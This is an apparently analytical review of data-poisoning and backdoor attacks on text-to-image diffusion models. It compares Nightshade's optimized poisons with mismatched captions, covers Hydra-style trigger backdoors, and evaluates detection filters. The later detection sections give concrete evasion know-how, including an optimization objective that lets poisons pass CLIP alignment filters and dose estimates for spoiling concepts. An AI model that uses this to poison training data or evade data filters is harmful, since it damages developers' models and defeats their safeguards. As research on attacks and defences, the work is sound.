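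Mismatched captions for 100 words gave an AD of 0.470 and a utility of 0.576. Optimized poisons for 500 words gave a slightly lower AD, 0.465, but a utility of only 0.473, so the training set that was easier by this measure produced the worse model. Ding and colleagues warn against comparing AD values across datasets, but these two cases share a base model and a source of clean images.

An obvious explanation for the difference in strength is the number of poisons, since the optimized set contained 20,000 and the mismatched set 4,000. Each optimized poison is barely detectable with CLIP but still changes the generator, so AD underestimates the effect of a large number of them.

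AD tracks damage more closely when the comparison is limited to mismatched pairs and a single base model, but it still leaves out much of what determines damage. When Ding and colleagues repeated the 500-word attack on less common words, those ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency, AD was 0.599 instead of 0.592, and utility on unpoisoned words was 0.392 instead of 0.375. But with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the base model, AD was 0.470 and utility was only 0.181, far below the 0.576 for version 1.5. In models trained from scratch, raising AD from 0.516 to 0.592 didn't lower utility.

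It also has little to do with attacks on a single word. Ding and colleagues trained five models, each on data in which 1% of the samples were poisons targeting one word. AD averaged 0.4444, almost the same as for clean data, but only 11.6% of the pictures for the poisoned word matched the prompt, compared with 83.2% for clean words. Most of the wrong pictures still looked good, so the models had apparently learned to draw something else properly.

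Ding and colleagues conclude that when AD stays low, a model can learn the false association as easily as a true one. A low AD is therefore no disadvantage to an attacker who wants "dog" to produce cats. A high AD matters to an attacker who wants to wreck the whole model, but the CLIP measurement can't be used to predict which kind of poison will do that better.

### Conflicts between attacks

In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the graph-alignment view with an account of conflicting gradients. They study backdoors, which make a model draw the wrong thing only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger word. Different people often modify the same public model one after another, so it can accumulate several backdoors.

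They identify two ways that poisoning attacks can clash. If separate attackers link the same concept to different destinations, their gradients conflict. Cross-attention may also direct several poisoned concepts to the same regions of the picture, mixing their content. In their formula, the total change to cross-attention is a sum of gradients, one for each poisoned destination, so contradictory gradients can cancel. This extends the interference argument from single samples to whole attacks. The extended argument doesn't favor optimized images, since a dog photo altered to match its anchor has the same gradient as the anchor.

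Their method, Hydra, picks triggers that disturb other concepts as little as possible and trains on clean examples at the same time. With 8 attackers and 500 pairs of concepts, it reached a success rate of about 95% while the model still generated good images for ordinary prompts. A model can evidently hold hundreds of false associations without imploding if they don't contradict each other. But Hydra's attackers have an easier job than someone who posts poisons on the web, because they control the fine-tuning. They also don't have to override everything the model has learned about dogs, since "dog" keeps its normal meaning whenever the trigger is absent.

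## Dose experiments: how many samples each poison needs

The claim that optimized poisons need far fewer samples rests on one set of experiments, which Shan and colleagues ran for the Nightshade paper in 2023. They added increasing numbers of poison samples to a model's training data and recorded how often the model then failed to draw the attacked concept. Shan repeated the figures unchanged in a 2025 dissertation.

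### The set-up

Shan and colleagues used four models in the experiments. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public set of 3.3 million. Each training run took eight days on an A100 processor. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were public models that had already been trained, and the researchers trained them further on random pairs from LAION-5B, a web collection of several billion.

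The dose experiments targeted 121 concepts, 91 of them everyday objects such as "boat" and 30 of them art styles such as "cubism". Each object was randomly assigned another object as its target concept, and each style another style. Each poisoned model then generated 1,000 images per concept from prompts such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP classified every image as one of the 91 objects or 30 styles. With clean models, its label failed to match the prompted concept less than 8% of the time.

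They also recruited 185 people online, who each saw 20 images and rated on a five-point scale how well the prompt described each one. An image counted as a success for the attacker if the rater chose one of the two lowest answers. That makes 3,700 ratings, or about 925 per model if they were spread evenly, before dividing them among doses. The human percentages are therefore based on far fewer images than the CLIP ones. Success rates were generally higher when measured by human ratings than by CLIP.

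The optimized poisons didn't have to transfer between models, because Shan and colleagues computed them with the clean version of the model they were attacking.

The paper is inconsistent about some details. The main text gives 100,000 clean pairs for updating the public models, while the appendix gives 50,000. The appendix also lists 93 objects and 27 styles, which makes 120 concepts instead of 121. The success rate for SDXL with 200 optimized poisons is 91% in one table and 96% in another. The concept list hardly matters, and the two SDXL figures are a reason not to read much into differences of a few points. The size of the update matters more, since 1,000 poisons are 1% of 100,000 clean pairs but 2% of 50,000.

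### Results for mismatched captions

| Training | Mismatched pairs per concept | Success (CLIP) | Success (human raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 500 | 77% | 82% |
| From scratch | 1,000 | 92% | 98% |
| Continued | 750 | About 85% | About 85% |
| Continued | 1,000 | Over 90% | Over 90% |

In the sample pictures from SDXL, the effect is weak at 500 pairs and obvious at 1,000.

Both kinds of training take similar doses, even though the model trained from scratch saw an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept and the public models had already learned from about 986,000. But the poisons reach a public model in a small update. If related images are as common in the update as in the original data of roughly 600 million pairs, 100,000 new pairs contain only about 160 of them. The 750 mismatched pairs outnumber these by more than four to one. The model keeps some of what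 it learned earlier, but little in the update reinforces it.

Shan and colleagues found that mismatched pairs spoil styles more easily than objects. They think this is because a style covers the whole picture, while an object occupies only part of it. An attacker would therefore probably need fewer pairs than average for "cubism" and more for "dog". Rare concepts are also easier targets. In a test on 15 objects, the number of images related in meaning to a concept, including those captioned "puppy" for "dog", predicted the attack's success better than the number captioned with the concept's own word.

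### Results for optimized poisons

Nightshade reached a success rate of 70–80% with 50 poisons and over 84% with 200. Measured with CLIP, the success rate with 200 poisons was 96% for the model trained from scratch, 87% for Stable Diffusion 2, 90% for DeepFloyd, and 91% or 96% for SDXL. The wording of the prompt made little difference. SDXL still failed about 90% of the time when tested on over 300 prompts per concept, with wording such as "a blue dog" or "back view of a dog".

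At low doses, these rates understate the damage. Some of the pictures that CLIP still recognized as dogs had six legs. Shan and colleagues asked people to rate the images that counted as correct, and the raters found only 40% of them usable at 25 poison samples and 20% at 50.

Poison samples that target one concept also affect nearby concepts. The next table shows SDXL's failure rates for other concepts, grouped by their distance from the attacked concept in the text encoder's output.

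| Distance from the attacked concept | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

On average, five concepts lie within a distance of 3 from the poisoned concept, and another 13 lie between 3 and 6. A hundred poisons for "dog" should therefore spoil well over a dozen related words, such as "puppy" and "husky", most of the time. Beyond a distance of 9, the failure rate is no higher than for a clean model.

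Shan and colleagues poisoned a Stable Diffusion 2 model with 500 samples, then trained it on another 200,000 clean pairs. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

Wrecking a whole model takes many more poisons. With 100 for each of 250 concepts, or 25,000 in all, SDXL's average CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.24. The score measures how well images match their prompts, and a program that outputs random noise scores 0.20. The inconsistency about the number of clean pairs matters here, because 25,000 poisons equal a quarter of that number if it was 100,000 and half if it was 50,000.

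### What the 2% figure measures

A dose of 500 to 1,000 mismatched pairs equals 22–44% of the 2,260 related clean images used to train the model from scratch. Shan and colleagues report that Nightshade poisons equal to 2% of the related clean data are enough on average. These percentages come from different experiments, so dividing one by the other does not show that optimization makes poisons 11 to 22 times as efficient.

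To get the 2% figure, they added clean images from LAION-5B to the training data of the from-scratch model, so that each concept had between 5,000 and 100,000 related images. They then counted how many Nightshade poisons it took to exceed 90% success. The results follow the line

poisons needed = 0.02 × related clean images

which gives 100 poisons for 5,000 clean images and 2,000 for 100,000. The original average of 2,260 lies below this range. Extending the line down to it gives 45 poisons, but Nightshade's success rate with 50 was only 70–80%. The closest measured result is 96% with 200 poisons, which are equal to 9% of the 2,260 clean images. The fair comparison is therefore between 44% for mismatched pairs and at most 9% for Nightshade, a fivefold difference. They don't give a similar line for mismatched pairs, so it isn't known whether the gap would grow or shrink with more clean data.

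The 2% figure also shows that a hundred poisons wouldn't be enough to spoil a common word in a large model trained from scratch. Shan gives the share of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pairs that relate to various concepts:

| Concept | Share of related pairs | Related pairs | Poisons needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | About 12,500 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | About 394,000 |

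The figures for "dragon" and "portrait" are rough because they extrapolate the line far beyond 100,000 clean images. Much smaller doses worked on SDXL only because the poisons arrived in an update. At 2%, it would take almost 20,000 poisons to overcome the 986,000 images per concept that the public models had learned from.

### How large the saving is

When Shan and colleagues introduce Nightshade, they say it cuts the number of samples needed by an order of magnitude, or about tenfold. In the evaluation, they say about 100 samples are enough, less than 20% of what the simple attack needs. This implies only that the reduction is more than fivefold.

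The published results support different ratios depending on the success rate and the model:

| Model | Mismatched pairs | Optimized poisons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 500 (77%) | 50 (70–80%) | About 10 |
| SDXL | 750 (about 85%) | 100 (85%) | 7.5 |
| Trained from scratch | 1,000 (92%) | 200 (96%) | At least 5 |
| SDXL | 1,000 (over 90%) | 200 (91% or 96%) | About 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 750 (about 85%) | 200 (87%) | Just under 4 |

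These figures are rough, because the paper gives percentages for only a few doses and doesn't report the 750-pair result separately for the three updated models. "An order of magnitude" seems fair only if the attacker needs to spoil about three pictures in four. For a 90% success rate, the difference in the number of samples needed is closer to fivefold.

The graphs that plot both poisons together show Nightshade well ahead at low doses. But they stop at 300 samples, before mismatched pairs begin to work well, so they don't show how many samples mismatched pairs need. For the three updated models, the graphs compare Nightshade's results with the best mismatched-pair result among the three, which if anything favors mismatched pairs.

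### Why the perturbation can't take the credit

Nightshade's poisons also had more focused captions and generated anchors, so this comparison can't show how much of the reduction in samples comes from the perturbation. Shan and colleagues report no dose results for the same captions and anchors without the perturbation.

If 200 or fewer of these unperturbed pairs were enough to reach 90%, the captions and anchors would explain the entire reduction in the number of samples needed, and an attacker could achieve it with false captions, without optimizing any images. If it took close to 1,000 pairs, the perturbation itself would have to make the samples more effective.

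It's also unclear how much better Nightshade's captions were. The recipe keeps the 5,000 best, but Shan says the experiments started with only 5,000 random pairs from LAION-5B, in which case the ranking would have discarded nothing. A random 5,000 would include only about five pictures of dogs, too few to make 200 poisons, so he may have meant 5,000 pairs for each concept. If so, the captions were about the right subject but not especially focused, and the anchors would have to account for more of the reduction in the number of poisons needed.

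### Later evidence on the number of samples

Newer results from the same laboratory suggest that mismatched pairs don't always need such high doses. In 2025, Wu and colleagues updated public models on 12,500 pairs, including 125 mismatched pairs for each of 25 concepts. The success rate was 85% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93% for SDXL and 100% for FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture. In the Nightshade experiments, continued training required 750 pairs to reach 85%, six times as many. This reduction is about as large as the one credited to Nightshade, and it involved no optimization.

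Better images may be part of the reason, since Wu and colleagues chose pictures that CLIP assigned to their concept with over 99% confidence. But the smaller update is probably more important. The 125 pairs were 1% of the training set. The 1,000 pairs that gave over 90% in the Nightshade experiments were also about 1%, if the update had 100,000 clean pairs. The poison's share of the update seems to matter more than the number of pairs, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The 25 attacks also ran at the same time, so a quarter of the training set was poison, far more than one person could expect to achieve by posting images on the web.

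Wu and colleagues also measured a full dose curve, using a different kind of poison. They perturbed a picture of the destination concept so that a captioning model described it as the attacked concept. The result acts as a mismatched pair in training, although its picture carries a perturbation. These are the success rates for Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Poisons per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
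|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

Fifty of these poisons did slightly better than the 70–80% that Nightshade achieved with 50. But they made up 0.4% of the update, while Nightshade's 50 made up 0.05% of 100,000 pairs or 0.1% of 50,000. Nightshade therefore has a large advantage when the dose is measured as a share of the update, but none when it is measured by the number of samples. Someone would have to test both poisons on the same model, with updates of several sizes, to find out which comparison is right.

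Results from the one model that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, also fit the idea that success depends on the poisons' share of the training data. With 500 of these poisons per concept among about 500,000 pairs, or 0.1%, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. In the Nightshade experiments, 1,000 ordinary mismatched pairs among a million, also 0.1%, succeeded 92% of the time.

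No team outside the University of Chicago appears to have repeated the dose comparison between the two poisons by 2026. The claim in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that tens of poisons can be enough comes from the Nightshade paper. The nearest independent support is *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, by Wu, Yu and colleagues, who are based mainly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. They found that poisoning could make harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" produce unsafe images. This confirms that another group can make this general kind of attack work, but they didn't test whether optimized poisons need fewer samples.

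## What happens when both poisons are given in equal numbers

Nightshade's reported reduction in the number of poisons needed comes from comparing carefully made optimized poisons with ordinary mismatched pairs. In 2024, Ding and colleagues made the comparison more even by using equal numbers of both poisons and generated pictures of the destination concept for both, and found that the mismatched pairs did more damage.

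### The equal-dose experiment

This comparison and the Alignment Difficulty figures come from the same updates of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which used 40 poisons for each of 100, 250 or 500 common nouns.

Each updated model generated five pictures for each of 1,000 nouns, only some of which had been attacked. Utility requires visual appeal as well as accuracy, and a picture counted as accurate if its CLIP score for the prompt was above 0.236, a cutoff that about 10% of a clean model's pictures miss.

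| Words attacked | Poison | Utility | Accuracy on attacked words | Accuracy on other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.884 | – | 0.90 |
| 100 | Mismatched | 0.576 | 0.638 | 0.656 |
| 100 | Optimized | 0.663 | 0.81 | 0.717 |
| 250 | Mismatched | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.435 |
| 250 | Optimized | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.625 |
| 500 | Mismatched | 0.356 | 0.374 | 0.34 |
| 500 | Optimized | 0.473 | 0.584 | 0.548 |

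Mismatched pairs lowered utility and accuracy more than optimized poisons did at every dose. With 100 words attacked, for example, mismatched pairs lowered the model's utility by 0.308, while optimized poisons lowered it by 0.221. Across the three doses, the optimized poisons did 71% to 78% as much damage.

The gap looks larger when measured by the number of poisons needed for the same damage. If utility falls in a straight line between the measured points, poisoning 250 words with optimized poisons did about as much damage as poisoning 120 words with mismatched pairs, and poisoning 500 words with optimized poisons did as much as poisoning 200 with mismatched pairs. An attacker using optimized poisons would need 2 to 2.5 times as many.

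Visual appeal is the exception, with either 250 or 500 words attacked. At 250 words, 78% of pictures passed the visual appeal test after optimized poisoning and 82% after poisoning with mismatched pairs. This gap is too small to make up for the difference in accuracy.

This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the perturbation, because both kinds of poison used the same base model, dose, source of captions and type of destination picture. The main difference is that the mismatched-caption poisons put the destination picture itself into the training set, while the optimized poisons put in a disguised substitute. The disguised pictures were less effective, as one would expect if their features don't quite match those of their anchors.

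The comparison isn't perfectly matched, though. Ding and colleagues chose destinations at random and don't say whether a given word had the same destination under both poisons. They also give no error ranges for these results. They tested optimized poisons only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and used only mismatched pairs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and models trained from scratch.

### General damage and attacks on one word

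In the last two columns of the table, pictures for the attacked words were about as accurate as the rest, even though a successful attack on "dog" should ruin pictures of dogs and leave most other pictures alone. With optimized poisons for 100 words, 81% of the pictures for attacked words were accurate, compared with 72% for the others. Perhaps the altered photos kept enough of their original features to reinforce the words' correct meanings.

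Forty poisons per word, or 0.08% of the update, were apparently too few to redirect individual words, but together they damaged the model as a whole. The experiment ranks the two kinds of poison by how fast they damage a model, and that ranking might not hold for an attacker who only wants "dog" to produce cats.

The result for attacked words is also hard to reconcile with the Nightshade study, where 50 optimized poisons caused 70–80% of pictures to fail. Here, 40 poisons made with the same laboratory's code caused 19% to fail, compared with 10% for a clean model. Part of the difference must come from the tests. Shan and colleagues had CLIP pick the best label from 91 objects, so a cat drawn for "dog" would count as a failure. The same cat might pass Ding and colleagues' test, which only requires a minimum score for "a photo of dog". The base models also differed. Still, the gap is wide enough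 to make Nightshade's results with the fewest poisons look less reliable.

Ding and colleagues' attacks on one word at a time cut accuracy on that word to 11.6%, but they don't compare the two poisons at equal doses. They used only one kind of poison, at 12.5 times the dose per word of the main experiment, and the paper's appendix doesn't say which kind. Elsewhere the paper says that it uses optimized poisons by default, but the average Alignment Difficulty of 0.4444 suggests mismatched pairs. Based on figures from the main experiment, mismatched pairs would put that average at about 0.445 and optimized poisons at about 0.442.

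### Keeping the perturbation and dropping the rest

In an early test, Shan and colleagues found that poisons made with Glaze needed about 800 samples. They report that poisons made with existing perturbation methods like Glaze were often no stronger than mismatched pairs.

Glaze and Nightshade have nearly the same objective, so most of the gap between Glaze's 800 samples and Nightshade's 100 to 200 presumably comes from their other differences, above all their anchors. Nightshade's anchors resemble each other much more than Glaze's do.

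The test has limits. Shan and colleagues give a single number and don't say what success rate it stands for, which model they attacked or how they chose the captions. Assuming the captions were ordinary ones, the published doses fit into a grid:

| Picture in the training set | Without Nightshade's captions and anchors | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture of A | 750–1,000 | Not measured |
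| Perturbed picture of C | About 800 | 100–200 |

In the left column, adding a perturbation makes no real difference. In the bottom row, better captions and anchors cut the dose by a factor of four to eight. Ding and colleagues' experiment is relevant to the right column because its mismatched pairs used unaltered generated pictures and did more damage than the same number of optimized poisons. If that holds for attacks on a single word, the number in the empty cell should be no higher than 100 to 200.

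### A much stronger result for mismatched pairs

Wu and colleagues reached an 85% success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 125 mismatched pairs per concept. The rate stayed between 83% and 92% across two image collections and three captioning models.

Two of Ding and colleagues' experiments also fit the idea that the poison's share of the update matters more than the number of pairs:

| Experiment | Mismatched pairs per word | Share of the update | Words attacked at once | Pictures that failed |
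|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, three public models | 750 | 0.75% or 1.5% | Apparently 1 | About 85% |
| Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 125 | 1% | 25 | 83–92% |
| Ding and colleagues, ImageNet model | 50 | 1% | 10 | 98.7% |
| Ding and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40 | 0.08% | 100 | 36% |

Shan and colleagues have two figures because they give two sizes for their update.

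The ImageNet model is a small generator that Ding and colleagues trained on 1.2 million photos sorted into 1,000 classes. They then updated it on 5,000 pairs covering 100 of these classes. Each poisoned class had 50 mislabeled pairs and no correct ones, which made the attack easier, but those 50 pairs almost completely erased the class without any optimization. The failure rates in the table come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable, but three attacks at around 1% succeeded and the one at 0.08% mostly didn't.

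Wu and colleagues also trained for 5,000 steps with 256 pairs per step, which is 1.28 million examples, or about 102 passes over the 12,500 pairs. Their learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, was 2.5 times the rate Ding and colleagues adopted from the Nightshade study. A model trained on the same false pair a hundred times, with large steps, should learn it well. If the Nightshade runs made fewer passes over their larger updates, that would also explain some of the difference.

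Attacking 25 concepts at once may have helped as well. Poison made up a quarter of the update, and Ding and colleagues found that even 8% lowered accuracy from 90% to 66% on words nobody had attacked. Some of the failures that Wu and colleagues counted for "dog" may therefore come from the other 24 attacks. But this spillover isn't inevitable. In the ImageNet model, poisoning 10 classes lowered accuracy on the others only from 73.5% to 72.4%, although poison made up 10% of the update.

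None of this explains Nightshade's saving away, since Shan and colleagues added both kinds of poison to updates of the same size.

### A perturbation that seems to add strength

Wu and colleagues also have the best evidence against the view that perturbations only conceal. They compared their mismatched pairs with versions of the same pictures that they had perturbed to mislead a captioning model. These are the success rates on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

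| Image collection | Captioning model | Unperturbed | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | LLaVA | 88% | 92% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | BLIP-3 | 83% | 92% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | CogVLM | 87% | 88% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | LLaVA | 86% | 90% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | BLIP-3 | 92% | 98% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 85% | 95% |

The perturbed pictures did better in all six cases, by almost 6 points on average. Wu and colleagues give error ranges of 1 or 2 points, about what counting 250 pictures would produce. If the ranges cover only this counting error, they leave out the variation between training runs. Three of the gaps (6, 9 and 10 points) are still large compared with the counting error.

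A difference of a few percentage points in success rate can correspond to far fewer samples, because success rates rise slowly once they are high. In the last row, 125 unperturbed pairs gave 85%. Going by Wu and colleagues' dose curve, about 65 perturbed pictures would have reached the same rate, so the perturbation alone would have nearly halved the number needed. However, this row has the widest gap between the two kinds of poison, and on the larger models SDXL and FLUX they were within a percentage point of each other.

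Their explanation is that perturbed pictures change the model's weights more in the same number of steps. In support, they found that the perturbed pairs had a higher loss on the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 than the unperturbed ones did. That is suggestive, but a high loss only means that the model predicts a pair badly. A picture full of static would have a high loss too, and training on it wouldn't teach the model to draw cats. To check whether the perturbation makes the pictures themselves harder to predict, one could give the perturbed pictures true captions and see whether their loss is still higher than that of clean pictures.

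More mundane explanations are also possible. The captions may have differed, since a captioning model won't necessarily describe a perturbed picture the way it would describe a real picture of the attacked concept. The success rate also counts any failure to draw C as a success, so the extra failures could be spoiled pictures rather than additional cats. Wu and colleagues aimed their perturbation at the captioning model, but it was as large as those that other researchers have found to distort features in image generators.

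The finding is consistent with the argument that two pictures with identical features and captions have the same effect, because here the perturbation changes the features. It is also consistent with Ding and colleagues' result, because the two experiments used perturbations differently. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the perturbation had to give a picture of one thing the features of another, and presumably did so imperfectly. Wu and colleagues added the perturbation to a picture that already showed the destination concept. A perturbation can weaken a poison in the first situation, which is also Nightshade's, and strengthen it in the second.

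### Where the saving comes from

Most of the evidence suggests that Nightshade needs fewer samples because of its captions and anchors. Glaze used a similar perturbation without those anchors and did not reduce the number of samples needed. Ding and colleagues removed the perturbation, kept generated pictures of the destination, and got a stronger poison. Wu and colleagues' result is a reason for some caution, but they used a different kind of poison, and even their best case was a twofold reduction, well short of Nightshade's four- to tenfold reduction.

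This is still an argument by elimination. It combines one unexplained number for Glaze with an experiment on general damage, and it can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the anchors. All three papers come from the same laboratory, and none of them compares natural with generated pictures of A under the same captions.

That comparison would be fairly simple. All three conditions would use the same captions about dogs, paired with ordinary cat photos in the first, generated cats in the second, and dog photos altered to match those generated cats in the third. Each run would attack only "dog", and the scoring would count how many of the model's pictures show a cat and how many fail to show a dog. Wu and colleagues needed 1.2 days on one A100 processor to update Stable Diffusion 2.1. At that rate, testing all three conditions at 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 poisons would take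 about 18 days.

If generated cats are much more effective than ordinary cat photos, the anchors account for most of the poison's strength. If both work with 200 samples, the captions account for most of it. If the altered dog photos are more effective than both, the perturbation itself makes a poison stronger, and the idea that it can only imitate its anchor is wrong.

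## Detection experiments: which poison can be found

In the experiments so far, every poison reached the model. Developers can filter their data before training, and if a filter catches one kind of poison more often than the other, an attacker has to supply more samples of that kind to get the same number through. In 2023, Shan and colleagues tested several filters on Nightshade's optimized poisons, but they tested only one, the alignment filter, on mismatched pairs as well.

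### The alignment filter

The results below are for a CLIP-based filter with a 10% false positive rate, so it also discards a tenth of the clean pairs.

| | Mismatched pairs | Optimized poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of poisons caught | 89% | 47% |
| Precision (share of discarded pairs that are poisons) | 91% | 63% |

A mismatched pair gets a low CLIP score because its caption is false. CLIP still classifies a dog image altered by Nightshade as a dog, because the perturbation isn't aimed at CLIP.

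The altered photos must score slightly worse as dogs than clean photos do, though. If they scored the same, the filter would catch 10% of them, but it caught nearly five times as many. This fits the small rise in CLIP distance that Ding and colleagues measured for optimized poisons.

The two precision figures aren't comparable, because precision depends on how much of the test data is poison. Based on the published numbers, poison made up about 53% of the data in the test of mismatched pairs and 27% in the test of optimized poisons. If both tests had used half poison and half clean data, precision would have been 90% and 82%, a much smaller gap.

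### How many samples get through

Suppose an attacker adds 300 samples for "dog". The filter leaves about 33 of them if they are mismatched pairs and 159 if they are optimized poisons. In the Nightshade experiments, poisoning a model during continued training took 750 to 1,000 mismatched pairs, so 300 would have been too few even without a filter. The 159 optimized poisons are still within the 100 to 200 range where Nightshade worked.

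The attacker could also add more samples to make up for the losses. The next table shows how many samples the attacker would have to supply for the SDXL doses, assuming the filter keeps catching the same shares.

| Attack success on SDXL | Mismatched, no filter | Optimized, no filter | Mismatched, filtered | Optimized, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 85% | 750 | 100 | 6,800 | 190 |
| Over 90% | 1,000 | 200 | 9,100 | 380 |

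The optimized poison needs 5 to 7.5 times fewer samples than mismatched pairs when there is no filter, and 24 to 36 times fewer when there is one. The filter makes the advantage almost five times larger, and that increase comes from the perturbation. Even if mismatched pairs with Nightshade's captions and anchors worked with only 200 samples, the attacker would have to supply about 1,800 to get 200 past the filter.

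### What the filter costs

Real training data contains far less poison than these tests did. With 300 poisons among 100,000 pairs, the filter discards about 10,000 clean pairs, along with 267 of the poisons if they are mismatched pairs or 141 if they are optimized. Precision falls to about 3% for mismatched pairs and 1% for optimized poisons. Someone trying to identify the attacked word would have to look through about 38 discarded pairs for each mismatched pair, or 72 for each optimized poison.

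The filter is therefore a poor way to identify an attack, but it can still protect the model. The tenth of the clean data that it removes consists of the pairs whose captions fit worst, which developers often want to drop anyway. Wu and colleagues say that model trainers typically remove pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.2. A developer who does this to improve quality may also get some protection from mismatched pairs, though how much depends on the cutoff.

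### A perfect score, and how attackers got around it

In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested an alignment filter that caught every poison at a false positive rate of 5%. Their poisons used perturbed pictures that had misled the captioning model CogVLM. If such a perturbation affects CLIP at all, it should move the picture toward the false caption and help the pair pass the filter. An ordinary mismatched pair, with an unaltered picture and the same caption, should therefore be at least as easy to catch.

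This filter likely did better than the one in the Nightshade study for a few reasons. CogVLM had also written the captions for the clean pairs, and captions written for a picture usually fit it better than text from a web page. With fewer badly captioned clean pairs, the pairs with false captions stand out more. The test also used only four combinations of attacked and destination concept, with pictures that showed their concept very clearly.

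The same researchers then designed poisons to get past the filter. They added a term to the optimization that rewards a high CLIP similarity between the perturbed picture and the false caption:

minimize Dist(φ(JPEG(x + δ)), φ(xₜ)) − α · sim(x + δ, cₜ)

Here x is a picture of the destination concept, such as a statue, and δ is the perturbation. The picture xₜ shows the attacked concept, such as a cat, and cₜ is its caption. The captioning model's image encoder is φ, and JPEG is a simulated compression step that makes the perturbation survive real compression. The first term makes the captioning model misidentify the statue as a cat. The second does the same for CLIP, with weight α. Each pixel value may change by at most 16/255.

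The filter caught 6% of these poisons, hardly more than the 5% of clean pairs it discarded. The attackers knew exactly which filter would be used, which few real attackers would. But the filter also caught only 13% of a second version, which they optimized against eight open image encoders without the CLIP term. Four of the eight were OpenAI's CLIP encoders, so the filter may have used a model that the attackers had optimized against.

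An attacker can hide even a plainly false caption from an alignment filter, although a person would still see a statue with a caption about a cat. These poisons also passed the filter more often than Nightshade's altered dog images did, though the two studies used different data. Optimizing against the filter's own encoder helps most in evading this kind of filter, and Nightshade doesn't do this. A Nightshade poisoner could presumably add a similar CLIP term, but it would use some of the perturbation budget.

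### Filters that don't check the caption against the image

The table shows the share of poisons each filter caught. The middle column is for Wu and colleagues' perturbed pictures with false captions, before they adapted them to the filter.

| Filter | Mismatched, unaltered picture | Mismatched, perturbed picture | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-caption alignment | 89% | 100% | 47% |
| High training loss | No test | 45% | 47% |
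| Gradient outliers | No test | No test | Under 32% |
| Image quality | No test | 6% | No test |
| Caption quality | No test | 1% | No test |

Wu and colleagues set all their filters to a false positive rate of 5%, so a filter that discarded pairs at random would catch 5% of the poisons. The two quality filters did no better than that. The image filter, which rated pictures with a CLIP-based aesthetics model, still failed when the perturbation was twice as large. The caption filter compared each caption's wording with a set of good captions, so a fluent false caption passes easily.

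**High training loss.** A filter can run each image-caption pair through a clean model and discard the pairs for which the model predicts the added noise poorly. The loss is computed from the output of the generator's own encoder, where an optimized poison's mismatch with its caption is visible, so one would expect the filter to catch both kinds of poison about equally often.

Mismatched pairs may evade this filter slightly more often. Wu and colleagues found that unaltered mismatched pairs had a lower loss than their perturbed ones, so the filter would presumably catch fewer than 45% of them. It can't stop either attack. Removing 45% of 125 poisons leaves about 69, and Wu and colleagues' dose curve shows that many still succeeding more than 80% of the time. The filter also removes clean pairs with high loss, which are often the ones the model has most to learn from.

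The gradient-outlier filter looks for samples with unusual gradients. It caught fewer than 32% of the optimized poisons, so more than 200 of 300 would survive. It also works on the generator's features, so there is no obvious reason it would treat mismatched pairs differently.

**Concept frequency.** A developer can watch for a sudden rise in the number of pairs about one concept. This check uses only the captions, which are about dogs in both kinds of poison, so the only difference is how many samples the attacker adds. A random update of 100,000 web pairs would contain roughly 160 images related to an average concept. Adding 300 optimized poisons would nearly triple that number, and adding 1,000 mismatched pairs would multiply it by seven. In a collection of hundreds of millions of pairs, neither addition would be noticeable for a common word.

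A rise can also have a harmless cause, such as a news story, and it identifies a word but not which of its pairs are false. Running the alignment filter on only the suspicious word's pairs would help, and it would remove about 16 clean pairs instead of 10,000. About 144 clean pairs would remain, along with either 33 mismatched pairs or 159 optimized poisons, so the optimized poisons would still outnumber the clean pairs.

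### LightShed, a detector built for perturbations

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) looks for the perturbation itself, whereas the filters above look for the effects of poisoning. Glaze and Nightshade are free to download, so a developer can run them on any number of clean pictures and train a detector on the results. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, LightShed detects altered images, learns what the perturbations look like from public examples, and removes them.

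*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes the detector as an autoencoder with a different purpose from the one in Stable Diffusion. Its encoder suppresses the picture's content, and its decoder is meant to output only the perturbation. For a clean picture, the output should be almost blank. The program measures the entropy of the output, which is zero if the output is blank and rises as its values become more varied. If the entropy is above about 0.07, the program flags the picture as altered. It can then subtract the output from the picture to estimate the original.

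Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. At those rates, it would find all 300 optimized poisons in the earlier example without losing any clean data. Precision depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, the detector would flag about 100 clean pictures among the 100,000, and a quarter of the flagged pictures would be clean.

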